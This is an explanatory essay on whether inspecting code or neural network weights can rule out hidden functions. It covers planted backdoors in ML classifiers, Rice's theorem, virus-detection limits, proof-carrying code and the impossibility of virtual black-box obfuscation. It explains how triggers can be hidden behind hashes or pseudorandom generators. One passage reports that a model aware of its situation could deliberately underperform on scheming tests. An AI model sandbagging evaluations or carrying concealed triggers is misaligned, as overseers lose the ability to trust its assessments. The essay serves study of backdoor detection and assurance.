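# Program obfuscation and the limits of inspecting code and neural network weights for hidden functions

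## What does it take to show that a program does nothing hidden?

Hidden functionality is behaviour that a program can show on some input but that its users and reviewers do not know about. The input or condition that sets it off is called the trigger. Hidden functionality can be accidental, as when a programmer overlooks a case that nobody has run into yet. If someone adds it deliberately and knows the trigger, it is a backdoor. A program with a backdoor can work correctly for everyone who examines it and still contain a function that only its author can use.

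*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an imaginary bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or refuse loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications the company never saw, finds the promised accuracy and starts using it. But the company has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved with a very slight change, for instance to the last digits of the sum requested, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank's test was a good check of accuracy, but it had almost no chance of finding the backdoor, because a random sample of ordinary applications will not contain the altered ones.

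Suppose the company now gives the bank the complete description of the classifier, including every number in it. Can the bank establish that the classifier contains nothing harmful?

### Four ways to write down a computation

The form of the complete description depends on the program. Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, defines it in its glossary entry *Source code* (2025) as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. A build process turns source code into compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor carries out. Compiled code performs the same computation, but the build usually removes the comments and most of the names that help people see what each part is for.

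A logic circuit describes a computation using only gates, each of which takes in one or two bits (0s or 1s) and puts out one bit. An AND gate, for example, puts out 1 only if both inputs are 1. For inputs of a known length, any program that stops within a known number of steps has an equivalent circuit. Theorists like circuits because they have no loops, so bits go in at one end and an answer comes out at the other.

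A neural network is described by its architecture (which units feed which) and its weights, which are numbers set by training. In the simplest kind of network, each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. A unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and 1, and a threshold of 2 is an AND gate. With a threshold of 1, it is an OR gate. A unit with one input, a weight of −1, and a threshold of 0 is a NOT gate. These three gates are enough to build any circuit, and Goldwasser and colleagues include a proof that every circuit whose gates take a bounded number of inputs has a network of the same depth that computes the same function. So whatever someone can hide in a circuit can in principle be put into a network.

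Weights are unusual for an inspector to read, though, because nobody chose the individual weights of a large network. A training procedure adjusted them all together until the outputs were good enough, whereas a person chose each line of source code for some reason, good or bad.

Official reviewers also examine more than source code. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), which sets the US rules for such software, covers machine instructions, programmable logic and custom chips, as well as configuration and data files that affect what a weapon system does.

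### Outside the box and inside it

An inspector with black-box access can only feed a program inputs and see its outputs. An inspector with white-box access has all of the code, or a network's architecture and all its weights. The terms come from software testing. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines black box testing as testing that assumes no knowledge of the internal structure of the thing under test, and white box testing as testing that assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of it.

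White-box access includes black-box access, since anyone who has a program's full description can run it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) points out that white-box access to a neural network also lets auditors attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further. They can see its weights, the intermediate values it computes as it runs, and its gradients, which show how the result would change if each number were changed slightly. The paper also describes a third kind of access, called outside-the-box access, to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which helps auditors decide where to look.

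*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, argues that the results of black-box tests are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Someone reading source code can misunderstand it, or can be reading a different version from the one in use. Testing the running system avoids both problems, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

### Three claims an inspector might make

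After the work is done, an inspector might report any of three things:

- "I found something."
- "I looked and found nothing."
- "There is nothing to find."

An inspector who finds a hidden function can prove it with one input that makes the program misbehave, and anyone can run that input to check. If she finds nothing, the value of that result depends on where she looked, how hard she looked, and whether the program's author could guess where she would look. To prove that nothing is hidden, she must establish that the program behaves as it should on every input it could ever receive, including those nobody has thought of.

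Where certification matters most, it requires showing that a program has nothing hidden in it. The Department of the Air Force's most demanding independent reviews must ensure that software "cannot perform in any way that could contribute to a nuclear safety violation". The review team has to verify that the system performs authorised functions when authorised to do so, "and nothing else", and that it contains no intentionally malicious software. An inspector who can report only that she found nothing has not met that standard, however long she searched.

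Failing to find hidden behavior does not prove that there is none. Google DeepMind made a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use, based on tests of whether its models could scheme, that is, covertly pursue their own aims. The models did poorly on the tests, and the company inferred that they lacked the abilities that scheming requires. External reviewers objected in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that failure on the stealth tasks is evidence of missing skills but not decisive evidence that a model could not scheme covertly in real use. They also thought the argument circular, because a model with even modest awareness of its situation would have the means and the incentive to do badly on tests for that awareness. The tests can therefore show that the ability is absent only if one already assumes that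 it is.

That case concerns a missing ability rather than a planted function, but the inference has the same gap. The reviewers add that safety assurance for systems that could cause severe harm typically means demonstrating a failure probability of around $10^{-9}$. They know of no method that achieves this for conventional safety-critical systems through black-box testing alone.

### A trigger 128 bits long

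In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing is very effective at showing the presence of bugs but can never show their absence. His example was his university's computer, which multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such pairs, and the machine did about $2^{14}$ multiplications a second, so trying them all would have taken about 30,000 years. A tester could therefore try only a negligible fraction of the pairs and would miss whole classes of critical cases.

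*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying every one of them proves the absence of bugs. Dijkstra's claim that testing can "never" do this is therefore too strong. Faster hardware has made such a proof feasible even for his own example, a multiplier with $2^{54}$ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion multiplications a second, it would take about seven months to check every pair and rule out a hidden error.

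Every extra bit of input doubles the work of testing every input. A program that reads a 128-bit input, about the length of a sixteen-character password, has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Suppose it behaves correctly on all of them except one. An inspector who runs a billion tests a second for a year tries about $3 \times 10^{16}$ inputs, so the chance that she has found it is about 1 in $10^{22}$. A million such machines running for a century would raise that to 1 in $10^{14}$.

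Suppose she began the year thinking there was a 50% chance that the program had a single trigger, with no idea where it might be. A year of clean results should lower those odds by about one part in $10^{22}$, which leaves her belief practically unchanged.

Testing works much better against ordinary faults. If a bug spoils one input in a thousand, ten thousand random tests will miss it less than once in 20,000 attempts. But whoever writes a trigger chooses how rare it is. On random inputs, the program above fails with probability about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, nearly thirty orders of magnitude below the one-in-a-billion standard. It is still unacceptable if one person knows the input and can send it at will, and a failure rate averaged over random inputs does not measure that risk.

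This is why people turn from testing programs to reading them. Dijkstra concluded from his multiplier that, because treating the mechanism as a black box is impractical, one has to use its internal structure to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must. In the simplest version of the 128-bit program, a line of source code compares the input with a fixed number. A reader can find that line, and with it the trigger, in an afternoon, whereas testing would take $10^{22}$ years.

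Dijkstra wanted programmers to restrict themselves to "intellectually manageable programs", whose structure lets a person justify believing in them without excessive reasoning, instead of seeking methods to establish the correctness of arbitrary programs. This shifts part of the burden from the inspector to the author, who has to write a program the inspector can follow. An author with something to hide will write one that is hard to follow.

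### What a reader cannot do in the time available

If a program takes a 128-bit input and always stops, a reader with its complete code and unlimited time could find any hidden function by running it on all $2^{128}$ inputs. The question is how much work it takes to find one from the code, and cryptography has studied that kind of difficulty more precisely than any other field.

Computer scientists call a procedure *efficient*, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. On an input of 128 bits, a procedure that takes $n^3$ steps needs about two million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, as in the example. This definition is crude, since a procedure that takes $n^{100}$ steps also counts as efficient but is too slow to use, yet it has proved workable.

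A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given the output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient procedure has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces it. "Negligible" means that as the input size $n$ grows, the chance eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$, and the inverse of every other polynomial. Login systems store the output of such a function instead of the password itself. Someone who steals the file has white-box access to the stored record and can check guesses, but cannot work backwards to a long random password and so cannot log in.

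Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the most famous open question in theoretical computer science by showing that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist because a few candidates have resisted decades of attack. Impossibility results that rest on this assumption are conditional, but much of everyday computer security already relies on the same assumption.

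*Digital signatures* can be built from one-way functions. The signer produces signatures with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a message, even after seeing signatures on other messages of their choice. Valid signatures are therefore inputs that everyone can recognise but only the signer can find. Goldwasser and colleagues use this property in their proofs about backdoors in neural networks.

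Two things are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient procedure can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. Formally, one compares two sources of samples, $P$ and $Q$, and a procedure $A$ that looks at a sample $Z$ and answers 1 or 0. The sources are indistinguishable if, for every efficient $A$, the gap

$$\left|\Pr_{Z \sim P}[A(Z)=1] - \Pr_{Z \sim Q}[A(Z)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. The two sources may be very different in fact. The definition asks only whether anyone with limited time can notice.

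The standard example is a *pseudorandom generator*, a procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a random one. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The program with the 128-bit trigger could be changed to stretch its input to 256 bits with a pseudorandom generator and misbehave if the result equals a certain 256-bit number in its code.

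The author may have chosen that number by tossing coins. The generator can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings, so the chance that some input produces the number is at most 1 in $2^{128}$, and the misbehaviour written into the program almost certainly can never happen. Or the author may have run the generator on a secret seed and copied down the result, in which case that seed triggers the misbehaviour. The two programs differ only in the number. A reader who could efficiently tell which one she had could also efficiently tell the generator's output from coin tosses, and by assumption nobody can do that. She can therefore understand every line of the program and still be unable to tell whether it has a trigger.

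A reviewer who sees an odd comparison in a program can reject the program for it, whether or not the comparison could ever trigger anything. But this works only if the comparison stays visible and she has the authority to reject what she cannot explain. An author might scramble the code until no line looks odd, or deliver a neural network with a few billion weights and no lines to read. Can full access to the code or weights then settle what tests cannot?

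## Why can no single tool check every program?

A theorem from 1953 shows that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it can do something forbidden, even when given the program's full text. A checker would need to handle every program because nobody knows beforehand what an author will deliver.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem is about what programs do, not how their code is written. The textbook chapter *Universality and uncomputability* illustrates the difference with two short C programs. One multiplies a number by 2, and the other starts from zero and adds 2 repeatedly in a loop. Only the second contains a loop, but both compute the same function on whole numbers from zero up, so "never returns less than it was given" is true of both. A property that depends only on the function a program computes is *semantic*. Once someone has written down which behaviour is forbidden,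 "this program never does it" is a semantic property.

Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure solves it for all programs. If such a procedure existed, called HALTS, a programmer could write a program that runs HALTS on its own text, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". HALTS would be wrong about this program either way, so HALTS cannot exist.

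Suppose a tool called CHECK reports, for any program, whether it ever outputs the word OPEN. We can then do the following with any program N.

1. Write a new program M that first runs N, throws away the result, and then outputs OPEN whatever its own input was.
2. If N stops, M outputs OPEN on every input. If N never stops, M never gets past its first step and outputs nothing.
3. Run CHECK on M. Its verdict reveals whether N stops.

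Nobody has to run M, and writing it only requires pasting some code together. Anyone with CHECK could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so CHECK cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on the word OPEN, only on the fact that some program has the property and an endless loop lacks it. If an endless loop has the property, the same proof works when the second step uses a program that lacks it and CHECK's answer is reversed.

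Rice proved the same result for programs that always finish, so a buyer cannot avoid the problem by refusing programs that could run forever. A variant of M shows why. It takes a number $z$, runs N for $z$ steps, and outputs OPEN if N has stopped by then and SHUT otherwise. This program always finishes, and it outputs OPEN on some input if and only if N eventually stops. No general tool can determine whether N stops, so none can determine whether the program has this trigger.

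### The virus that contradicts its detector

Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, reached a similar conclusion more directly. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a version of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) supposed that a procedure D could recognise every virus from its text. He then sketched a program that runs D on its own text and infects other programs only if D classifies it as not a virus. D is wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if D flags it and spreads if D clears it.

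The argument has a small gap. Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, credit Franz Steinparz with noticing that D might itself be a virus. In that case the contradictory program spreads an infection just by running D, so D can correctly flag it. Cohen later gave a proof that avoids this gap, by reduction from the halting problem. Evans (2017) gives a proof of this kind in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. It adds an infection step after an arbitrary program N, so that the combined program infects files only if N halts. Because N might already be a virus, Evans first redirects everything N writes to a temporary copy of the files.

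The result shows only that every detector misjudges some program, and another detector may judge that program correctly. Cohen accepted this. A scanner could catch his example virus by looking for its first line, 1234567, though an attacker who knew about the scanner could change that line. Selçuk and colleagues describe a stronger result that David Chess and Steve White proved later. Chess and White's virus spreads only if a routine inside it fails to flag it, and it can replace that routine as it copies itself. For any proposed detector, some copy of the virus therefore contains that detector. If the detector flags this copy, the copy does not spread and the alarm is false, but if the detector clears it, the copy spreads. So even an analyst who has a sample and understands it completely cannot write an error-free detector for this one virus.

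Both constructions rule out only error-free detectors. If a detector flags Cohen's program, the program does nothing, so the detector has raised a false alarm on a harmless program. The construction therefore doesn't rule out a detector whose only mistakes are false alarms. Cohen suggested accepting many false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses. In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) proposed replacing the exact verdict with a risk assessment, which a procedure can carry out for a large class of program behaviours.

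### Finite programs: decidable, at a price

Turing's and Rice's proofs assume a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns argue in *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection* that such machines are a poor model of computers that catch viruses, partly for this reason. They call the usual undetectability results "too pessimistic".

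The halting problem can be solved for a machine with a fixed memory, because the machine can be in only a limited number of states. If it runs for more steps than it has states without stopping, it must have repeated a state, and as Evans explains, it will then go round the same cycle forever. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has $2^{1000}$ possible states, or about $10^{301}$, and nobody could wait for that many steps.

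Suppose an inspector can write a circuit $C$ that takes a program's input and outputs 1 if the program misbehaves on it and 0 otherwise. The program has a trigger exactly when some input makes $C$ output 1. Deciding whether such an input exists is the *circuit satisfiability* problem, which is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, and here the proof is the trigger. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP translates efficiently into this one, so an efficient method that worked for all circuits would solve every problem in NP efficiently and prove that P equals NP.

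An inspector might instead have a clean circuit $C_1$ and want to know whether the delivered circuit $C_2$ matches it on every input. She can join the two into a circuit that outputs 1 wherever they differ:

$$D(x) = C_1(x) \oplus C_2(x)$$

Two circuits agree on every input if and only if the circuit $D$, which outputs 1 exactly when their outputs differ, never outputs 1. Deciding whether they agree is coNP-complete. A single input on which they differ proves that they are not equivalent, but nobody knows a general way to write a short, checkable proof that two circuits are equivalent, which is what an inspector needs to certify that nothing is hidden. If every equivalent pair had such a proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

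These results concern the worst case, and many real programs are much easier to check. Selçuk and colleagues report that David Brumley's group built a tool, MineSweeper, to look for triggers in malicious software. It follows the different paths through a program and builds a formula for the condition under which each path runs. A solver then finds an input that satisfies the formula or determines that none exists. MineSweeper found the trigger in every sample of real malware the group tried, taking between 2 and 28 minutes.

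Those authors had not made their conditions hard to solve, and it takes very little to do so. A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, say 256 bits, and a good one is one-way. Consider a loan program with these lines:

```
if hash(input) == 5e1f...c07a:
    approve
else:
    apply the lending rules
```

Consider a program that runs a certain branch only when the hash of its input matches a stored 256-bit value. A reader can see that the branch exists and what it does. Some input almost certainly triggers it, because there are far more possible inputs than 256-bit strings. To find such an input, the reader or an automated solver would have to reverse the hash. Guessing at a billion inputs a second would take around $10^{60}$ years. Guessing would be faster if the author had hashed a common word, but a careful author would not do that.

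The comparison doesn't prove bad intent either, since a login program contains nearly the same lines for a good reason. In the loan program, the branch is a sign of bad intent because a lender has no use for it, and a reader can judge this without knowing the trigger.

### The right to reject

Rice's theorem and Cohen's argument rule out a tool that takes any program as input, always gives an answer and is never wrong. They do not rule out a certifier who rejects any program she cannot judge. She could avoid passing harmful programs by rejecting everything, but then she would be useless. The practical question is how many useful programs she can pass without passing a harmful one.

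Virus scanners let a program run when they can't tell whether it is malicious. Selçuk and colleagues describe a scanner, built by Mihai Christodorescu and others, that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour and returns either "yes" or "don't know". It caught all seven variants of each of two email worms, Netsky and Bagle, but missed all seven of a third, Sober, because the prototype could not handle calls to one of Microsoft's software libraries. An ordinary computer would therefore have run Sober, whereas a certifier would have blocked it until someone explained it.

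Rules that restrict how programs are written can let a certifier judge them. *Universality and uncomputability* gives the simplest example, a rule against loops. A program without loops always stops, so the rule removes the halting problem. It also excludes many harmless programs, which their authors have to rewrite. The US rules for nuclear weapon software similarly restrict what programmers may write so that a reviewer can follow the code.

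### Making the author supply the proof

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) goes further and requires the program's author to supply the proof. Its setting is a host computer that receives machine code from someone it has no reason to trust.

1. The host's owner publishes a safety policy, which states exactly which operations are allowed and under what conditions. It might permit a program to read only certain parts of memory.
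2. The author works out a *verification condition* for the program, a logical formula derived mechanically from the code and the policy. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. For each loop the author also has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time the loop comes round.
3. The author finds a proof of the formula and sends it along with the code.
4. The host derives the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof is valid. If it is not, the host refuses to run the program.

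This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because nobody has to find proofs for arbitrary programs. Finding a proof may take the author months or be impossible, and the host rejects even a safe program if its author cannot find one. Checking a finished proof is routine, and Necula reports that a simple version of his checker takes only a couple of pages of code. The host's owner has to trust that checker, the step that derives the formula, and the policy, but not the author or the tools that found the proof. If someone alters the code in transit, the old proof will normally fail, and if it still holds, the altered code also obeys the policy.

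Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs in an operating system that select which network messages an application should receive. The usual approach was to write them in a restricted language with no loops and check every use of memory as the filter ran. Necula's filters were written by hand in machine-level code, with proofs attached. They met the same safety policy and ran ten times faster.

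The guarantee covers only what is in the policy. Another of Necula's example programs adds up a list of integers and comes with a proof that it reads only valid memory and, if it finishes, returns an integer. A version that returned a wrong total for one particular list could satisfy the same policy, because a wrong total is still an integer. To exclude hidden functions, the policy would have to specify the right output for every input. According to *Universality and uncomputability*, even stating the right theorem to prove is often very hard. Necula also doubted that proving finished programs safe in this way would scale to realistic sizes, and he had more hope for compilers that produce the proof as they translate the source code.

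An inspector who must accept a program without a proof of how it behaves is in a much weaker position. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) note that Rice's theorem and the difficulty of the halting and satisfiability problems suggest she can do nothing useful with the program except run it, but they call that inference "highly speculative". If an author could make it true by scrambling the code, the result would resemble a version of Rice's theorem for inspectors with limited computing time.

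## Can a program be scrambled until only its behaviour shows?

Programmers can make code very hard to read. A 1998 winner of an international contest for such code, a translator between ordinary text and Morse code, looks like a page of random punctuation. But a patient reader can work through such a program, and nobody can guarantee that this will take her long. In a paper first published in 2001, Barak and colleagues asked whether scrambling could guarantee that someone who holds the code learns nothing from it beyond what she could learn by running it. They defined this ideal exactly and proved that no scrambler achieves it for every program.

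This theorem is not good news for inspection, though it can look that way. How the proof works explains why.

### The virtual black box

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same thing but is hard to understand. Barak and colleagues defined an ideal for obfuscation called the *virtual black box*, or VBB. The definition has three clauses, in which $C$ is a circuit, $|C|$ is its size and $O(C)$ is the obfuscator's output.

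1. **Same function.** On every input, $O(C)$ gives the same output as $C$.
2. **Modest slowdown.** The size of $O(C)$ is at most $p(|C|)$, where $p$ is a polynomial fixed in advance.
3. **Virtual black box.** For every efficient procedure $A$ there is an efficient procedure $S$ and a negligible function $\alpha$ such that, for every circuit $C$,

$$\left|\Pr[A(O(C))=1] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|})=1]\right| \le \alpha(|C|).$$

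In the third clause, $A$ is the reader. It takes the scrambled circuit, analyses it in any way, and outputs yes (1) or no (0). $S$, the simulator, gets only the circuit's size, given by the string of ones $1^{|C|}$, and black-box access to $C$, shown by the superscript. The clause requires the simulator to answer yes almost exactly as often as the reader does, for every circuit. So if a reader can work out some yes-or-no fact from the scrambled code, somebody who only ran the program could have worked it out too.

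The slowdown clause rules out replacing a circuit with a complete table of its outputs. Such a table would show only the circuit's behaviour, but for a 128-bit input it would have $2^{128}$ rows.

Barak and colleagues deliberately limited the reader's output to one bit. If she could output anything, she could return $O(C)$ itself, which is a working program for the function. A black-box user usually can't write one, so the definition would fail for an uninteresting reason. Requiring only that no single yes-or-no fact leaks is the least anyone could demand, which makes the impossibility proof stronger.

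Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation does not hide what someone can learn by running the program. A VBB obfuscator has to remove every trace of a password that appears only in a comment, but if the program prints the password whenever someone types 0, the obfuscated program will print it too.

Such a tool has legitimate uses. Someone who had found a fast way to factor large numbers could sell a program that uses the method without revealing it. Before anyone had a working public-key cipher, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested that a "one-way compiler" might produce one by making an encryption program incomprehensible, so that its owner could publish it and remain the only one able to decrypt. But a general VBB obfuscator would also make white-box access no more useful to an inspector than black-box access. A 128-bit trigger would be as hard to find by reading the code as by testing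 it.

### Running one program on the text of another

Barak and colleagues begin with a simpler case, in which the reader holds two scrambled programs. Choose two secret strings $a$ and $b$ at random, each $k$ bits long, and consider these programs:

$$\text{LOCK}(x) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } x = a\\ 00\ldots0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{TEST}(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(a) = b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

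The program LOCK outputs $b$ when given $a$. TEST takes the text of a program $P$ as its input, runs $P$ on $a$, and reports whether the output is $b$. BLANK outputs zeros on every input. Someone receives a scrambled TEST together with either a scrambled LOCK or a scrambled BLANK, and must determine whether the second program is LOCK or BLANK.

1. The reader runs the scrambled TEST on the text of the other program. If that program is LOCK, the answer is always 1, because scrambling has not changed what either program computes.
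2. If the other program is BLANK, the answer is 0, except in the freak case where $b$ is itself all zeros. That has probability $2^{-k}$.
3. A black-box user can send strings to the unknown program and can send programs of her own to TEST. She gets nothing but zeros unless she guesses $a$, or writes a program that happens to output $b$ on $a$. Each attempt succeeds with probability of about $2^{-k}$, so with $k = 128$ she is as badly placed as a tester looking for a 128-bit trigger.
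4. The reader therefore tells LOCK from BLANK practically every time. The simulator sees the same zeros in both cases and cannot, which violates the third clause.

The reader does not understand either text and never learns $a$ or $b$. Her only advantage is that she has a program's text, a short and complete description of a function, which she can give to TEST as input. The black-box user has only a list of answers, and she could not collect enough of them in a lifetime to describe the function completely. A cleverer method of scrambling would not help, because the argument uses only the fact that the scrambled programs still work.

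TEST has to run whatever program it receives, and that program might never halt, so Barak and colleagues make TEST stop after a fixed polynomial number of steps. The slowdown clause, which for programs of this kind also limits running time, ensures that a scrambled LOCK finishes before that limit.

The definition, however, is about scrambling one program, so the proof joins LOCK and TEST into one. Let BOTH be a program that takes an extra input bit and behaves as LOCK if the bit is 0 and as TEST if it is 1. A reader with the scrambled BOTH makes two copies, fixes the bit at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and runs the second on the text of the first, in effect running the program on itself. The decoy is now BLANK joined to TEST in the same way. Black-box access to a joined program is the same as black-box access to its parts, so the black-box user is no better off than before.

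For programs that accept inputs of any length, that completes the proof, and it rests on no unproven assumption.

### Making it work for circuits

The last step fails for circuits because each circuit accepts inputs of only one fixed length. The copies of BOTH that act as LOCK and TEST take the same number of input bits, and the text of the LOCK copy is longer than that, so it does not fit into the TEST copy. Giving TEST a longer input makes the whole circuit bigger, so the text is still too long.

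Barak and colleagues get round this by letting the reader feed LOCK in one gate at a time. They give TEST a secret encryption key and replace its single function with three services:

- It hands out the bits of $a$ in encrypted form.
- Given two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, such as AND, it returns the encrypted output of that gate.
- Given $k$ encrypted bits, it checks whether they decrypt to $b$. If they do, it reveals $a$.

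The reader asks for the encrypted bits of $a$. She then evaluates the circuit for LOCK on them, using the gate service once for each gate and keeping every value encrypted. After the last gate, she has an encryption of $b$, which is LOCK's output on $a$. She sends this to the checking service, which returns $a$ unencrypted. Finally, she runs the unknown circuit on $a$ and sees whether it outputs something other than zeros. Each request is short, however large the circuit is.

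A black-box user can call the same services, but she has no list of LOCK's gates to follow. She can combine encrypted bits of $a$ as many times as she likes, but she only gets more encrypted bits. The encryption must stay secure even against someone with access to the gate service, and Barak and colleagues prove that an ordinary kind of secret-key encryption does. Such encryption exists if and only if one-way functions exist.

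If one-way functions exist, no virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator works for all circuits, even with unlimited computing time. For efficient obfuscators, the result holds whether or not one-way functions exist. If an efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits existed, it could scramble a tiny circuit that outputs a secret bit at a secret point and 0 everywhere else. Producing the scrambled circuit would be easy, but recovering the secret bit from it would have to be hard, because someone with only black-box access could not find that bit. The obfuscator would therefore yield a one-way function, and the existence of one-way functions rules out such an obfuscator.

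### Closing the escape routes

So far the joined program leaks a single bit. Barak and colleagues make it leak more by adding a third part, which on input $a$ outputs the complete description of TEST and another random string, $c$. A reader who has found $a$ can now collect $b$, TEST and $c$, and rebuild the original circuit exactly. She can do this from *any* circuit that computes the same function, in roughly the square of the time that circuit takes to run. A black-box user cannot even tell $c$ from random bits. Barak and colleagues call programs with both properties unobfuscatable.

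"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" shows that general-purpose obfuscation remains impossible even if the scrambled program may make occasional mistakes, provided that the chance of a mistake on each input is small and depends only on the obfuscator's coin tosses. The paper leaves open the case of an obfuscator whose output only has to be right on most randomly chosen inputs.

Considering only simple circuits doesn't avoid the problem either. If factoring a certain kind of large number is hard, some threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot be obfuscated. Threshold gates are the units of the simplest kind of neural network, so under the same assumption, some networks with few layers compute functions that let anyone who holds the weights recover the entire original design, however the weights have been rewritten.

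The same trick can make useful cryptographic programs impossible to obfuscate. Suppose a designer changes a secure signature scheme so that each signature comes with two extras: the output of an unobfuscatable program on the message, and the signing key masked by that program's secret string. People who only receive signatures learn nothing useful from the extras. But anyone who obtains a working signing program, however scrambled, can recover the unobfuscatable program, then its secret string, then the key. So no general method can make every signing program safe to hand out. No sensible designer would attach those extras, though, and Barak and colleagues admit that their counterexample is "somewhat contrived".

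### Passwords can be hidden

At least one family of programs falls outside the theorem. A *point function* outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, as a password check does. The usual way to scramble one is to store only a hash of the password, as login systems do. *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes* notes that this fully meets the same-function clause only if no two inputs have the same hash, since a wrong password with the same hash as the right one would also be accepted.

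The third clause is harder to meet. A one-way function can reveal half its input, as long as the other half is hard to recover. VBB allows no such leak, so ordinary one-wayness is not enough. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), credit Ran Canetti and Hoeteck Wee with showing how to obfuscate point functions under various stronger assumptions. Even these methods cannot protect a password that is a dictionary word, since someone with only black-box access can guess it too.

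LOCK is a point function except that it outputs a string, instead of a 1, at its secret point. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* treats such programs as "digital lockers". To encrypt a message under a key, one publishes an obfuscated program that outputs the message when given the key. Learning anything about the message should then take as much work as trying every possible key. If such lockers exist, LOCK is safe by itself, and the reader in the proof succeeds only because the author has also given her TEST.

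A digital locker hides more from an inspector than the loan program that compared a hash of its input with a stored number did. In the loan program, she could not find the trigger, but she could see that the branch approved a loan. With a digital locker, she can see that the program stores something but can't read what it is. If the obfuscator also covers BLANK, she can't tell whether anything is stored at all.

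Point functions belong to a larger family, the *evasive functions*, which Communications of the ACM's *Researchers Probe Security Through Obscurity* describes as returning zero on almost every input and something useful on a select few. Omer Paneth, then a doctoral student at Boston University, gave the magazine the example of a software patch that filters out inputs that cause crashes. Its developer would like to scramble the patch so that nobody can use it to learn which inputs those are. According to Paneth, the 2001 proof does not cover such functions. That can be right only for circuits, since the version of BOTH that takes inputs of any length is itself zero almost everywhere. Even where the impossibility proof does not apply, someone still has to find an obfuscator, and as of 2006 Narayanan and Shmatikov, in *On the Limits of Point Function Obfuscation*, could list only point functions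 and simple extensions of them as successes.

Still, a check for a rare trigger is an evasive function, so the programs that most worry an inspector are among those the circuit version of the theorem covers least.

### Readers who know something else

Goldwasser and Kalai argued that the programs that can't be obfuscated are unlikely to all be contrived examples that nobody would want to scramble in practice. They started from the premise that someone reading a program usually has other information too.

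Goldwasser and Kalai give the example of Alice, who wants her assistant Bob to decrypt only her travel mail. She gives him an obfuscated program that contains her key, decrypts a message, and shows it only if the subject is travel. A month later she gives him another for recruiting mail. Each program might be a perfect black box when he holds it alone, but both contain the same key, and the VBB definition doesn't cover a reader who holds both. (LOCK and TEST were such a pair.) They therefore add an *auxiliary input* $z$ to the definition. A simulator with $z$ and black-box access must be able to compute any bit that a reader can compute from the obfuscated program and $z$.

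They treat two cases. In one, $z$ has nothing to do with the program being obfuscated, as when Bob also holds an obfuscated program containing Carol's unrelated key. For this case they prove that nobody can obfuscate a broad class of *filter functions*. A filter function does some job, such as signing or encrypting $x$, only for a user who also supplies a valid proof of some fact about $x$. For example, an authority might issue a certificate for an identity only to someone who can prove it is theirs. The result holds whenever the facts come from an NP-complete problem and the job is a pseudorandom function, a secure encryption algorithm or a randomised signature.

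In the other case, $z$ may depend on the program, and the result involves programs that hold one secret bit and reveal it to anyone who solves a public puzzle. Either nobody can obfuscate these programs for any NP-complete type of puzzle, or nobody can obfuscate any pseudorandom function, any secure encryption algorithm or any randomised signature algorithm.

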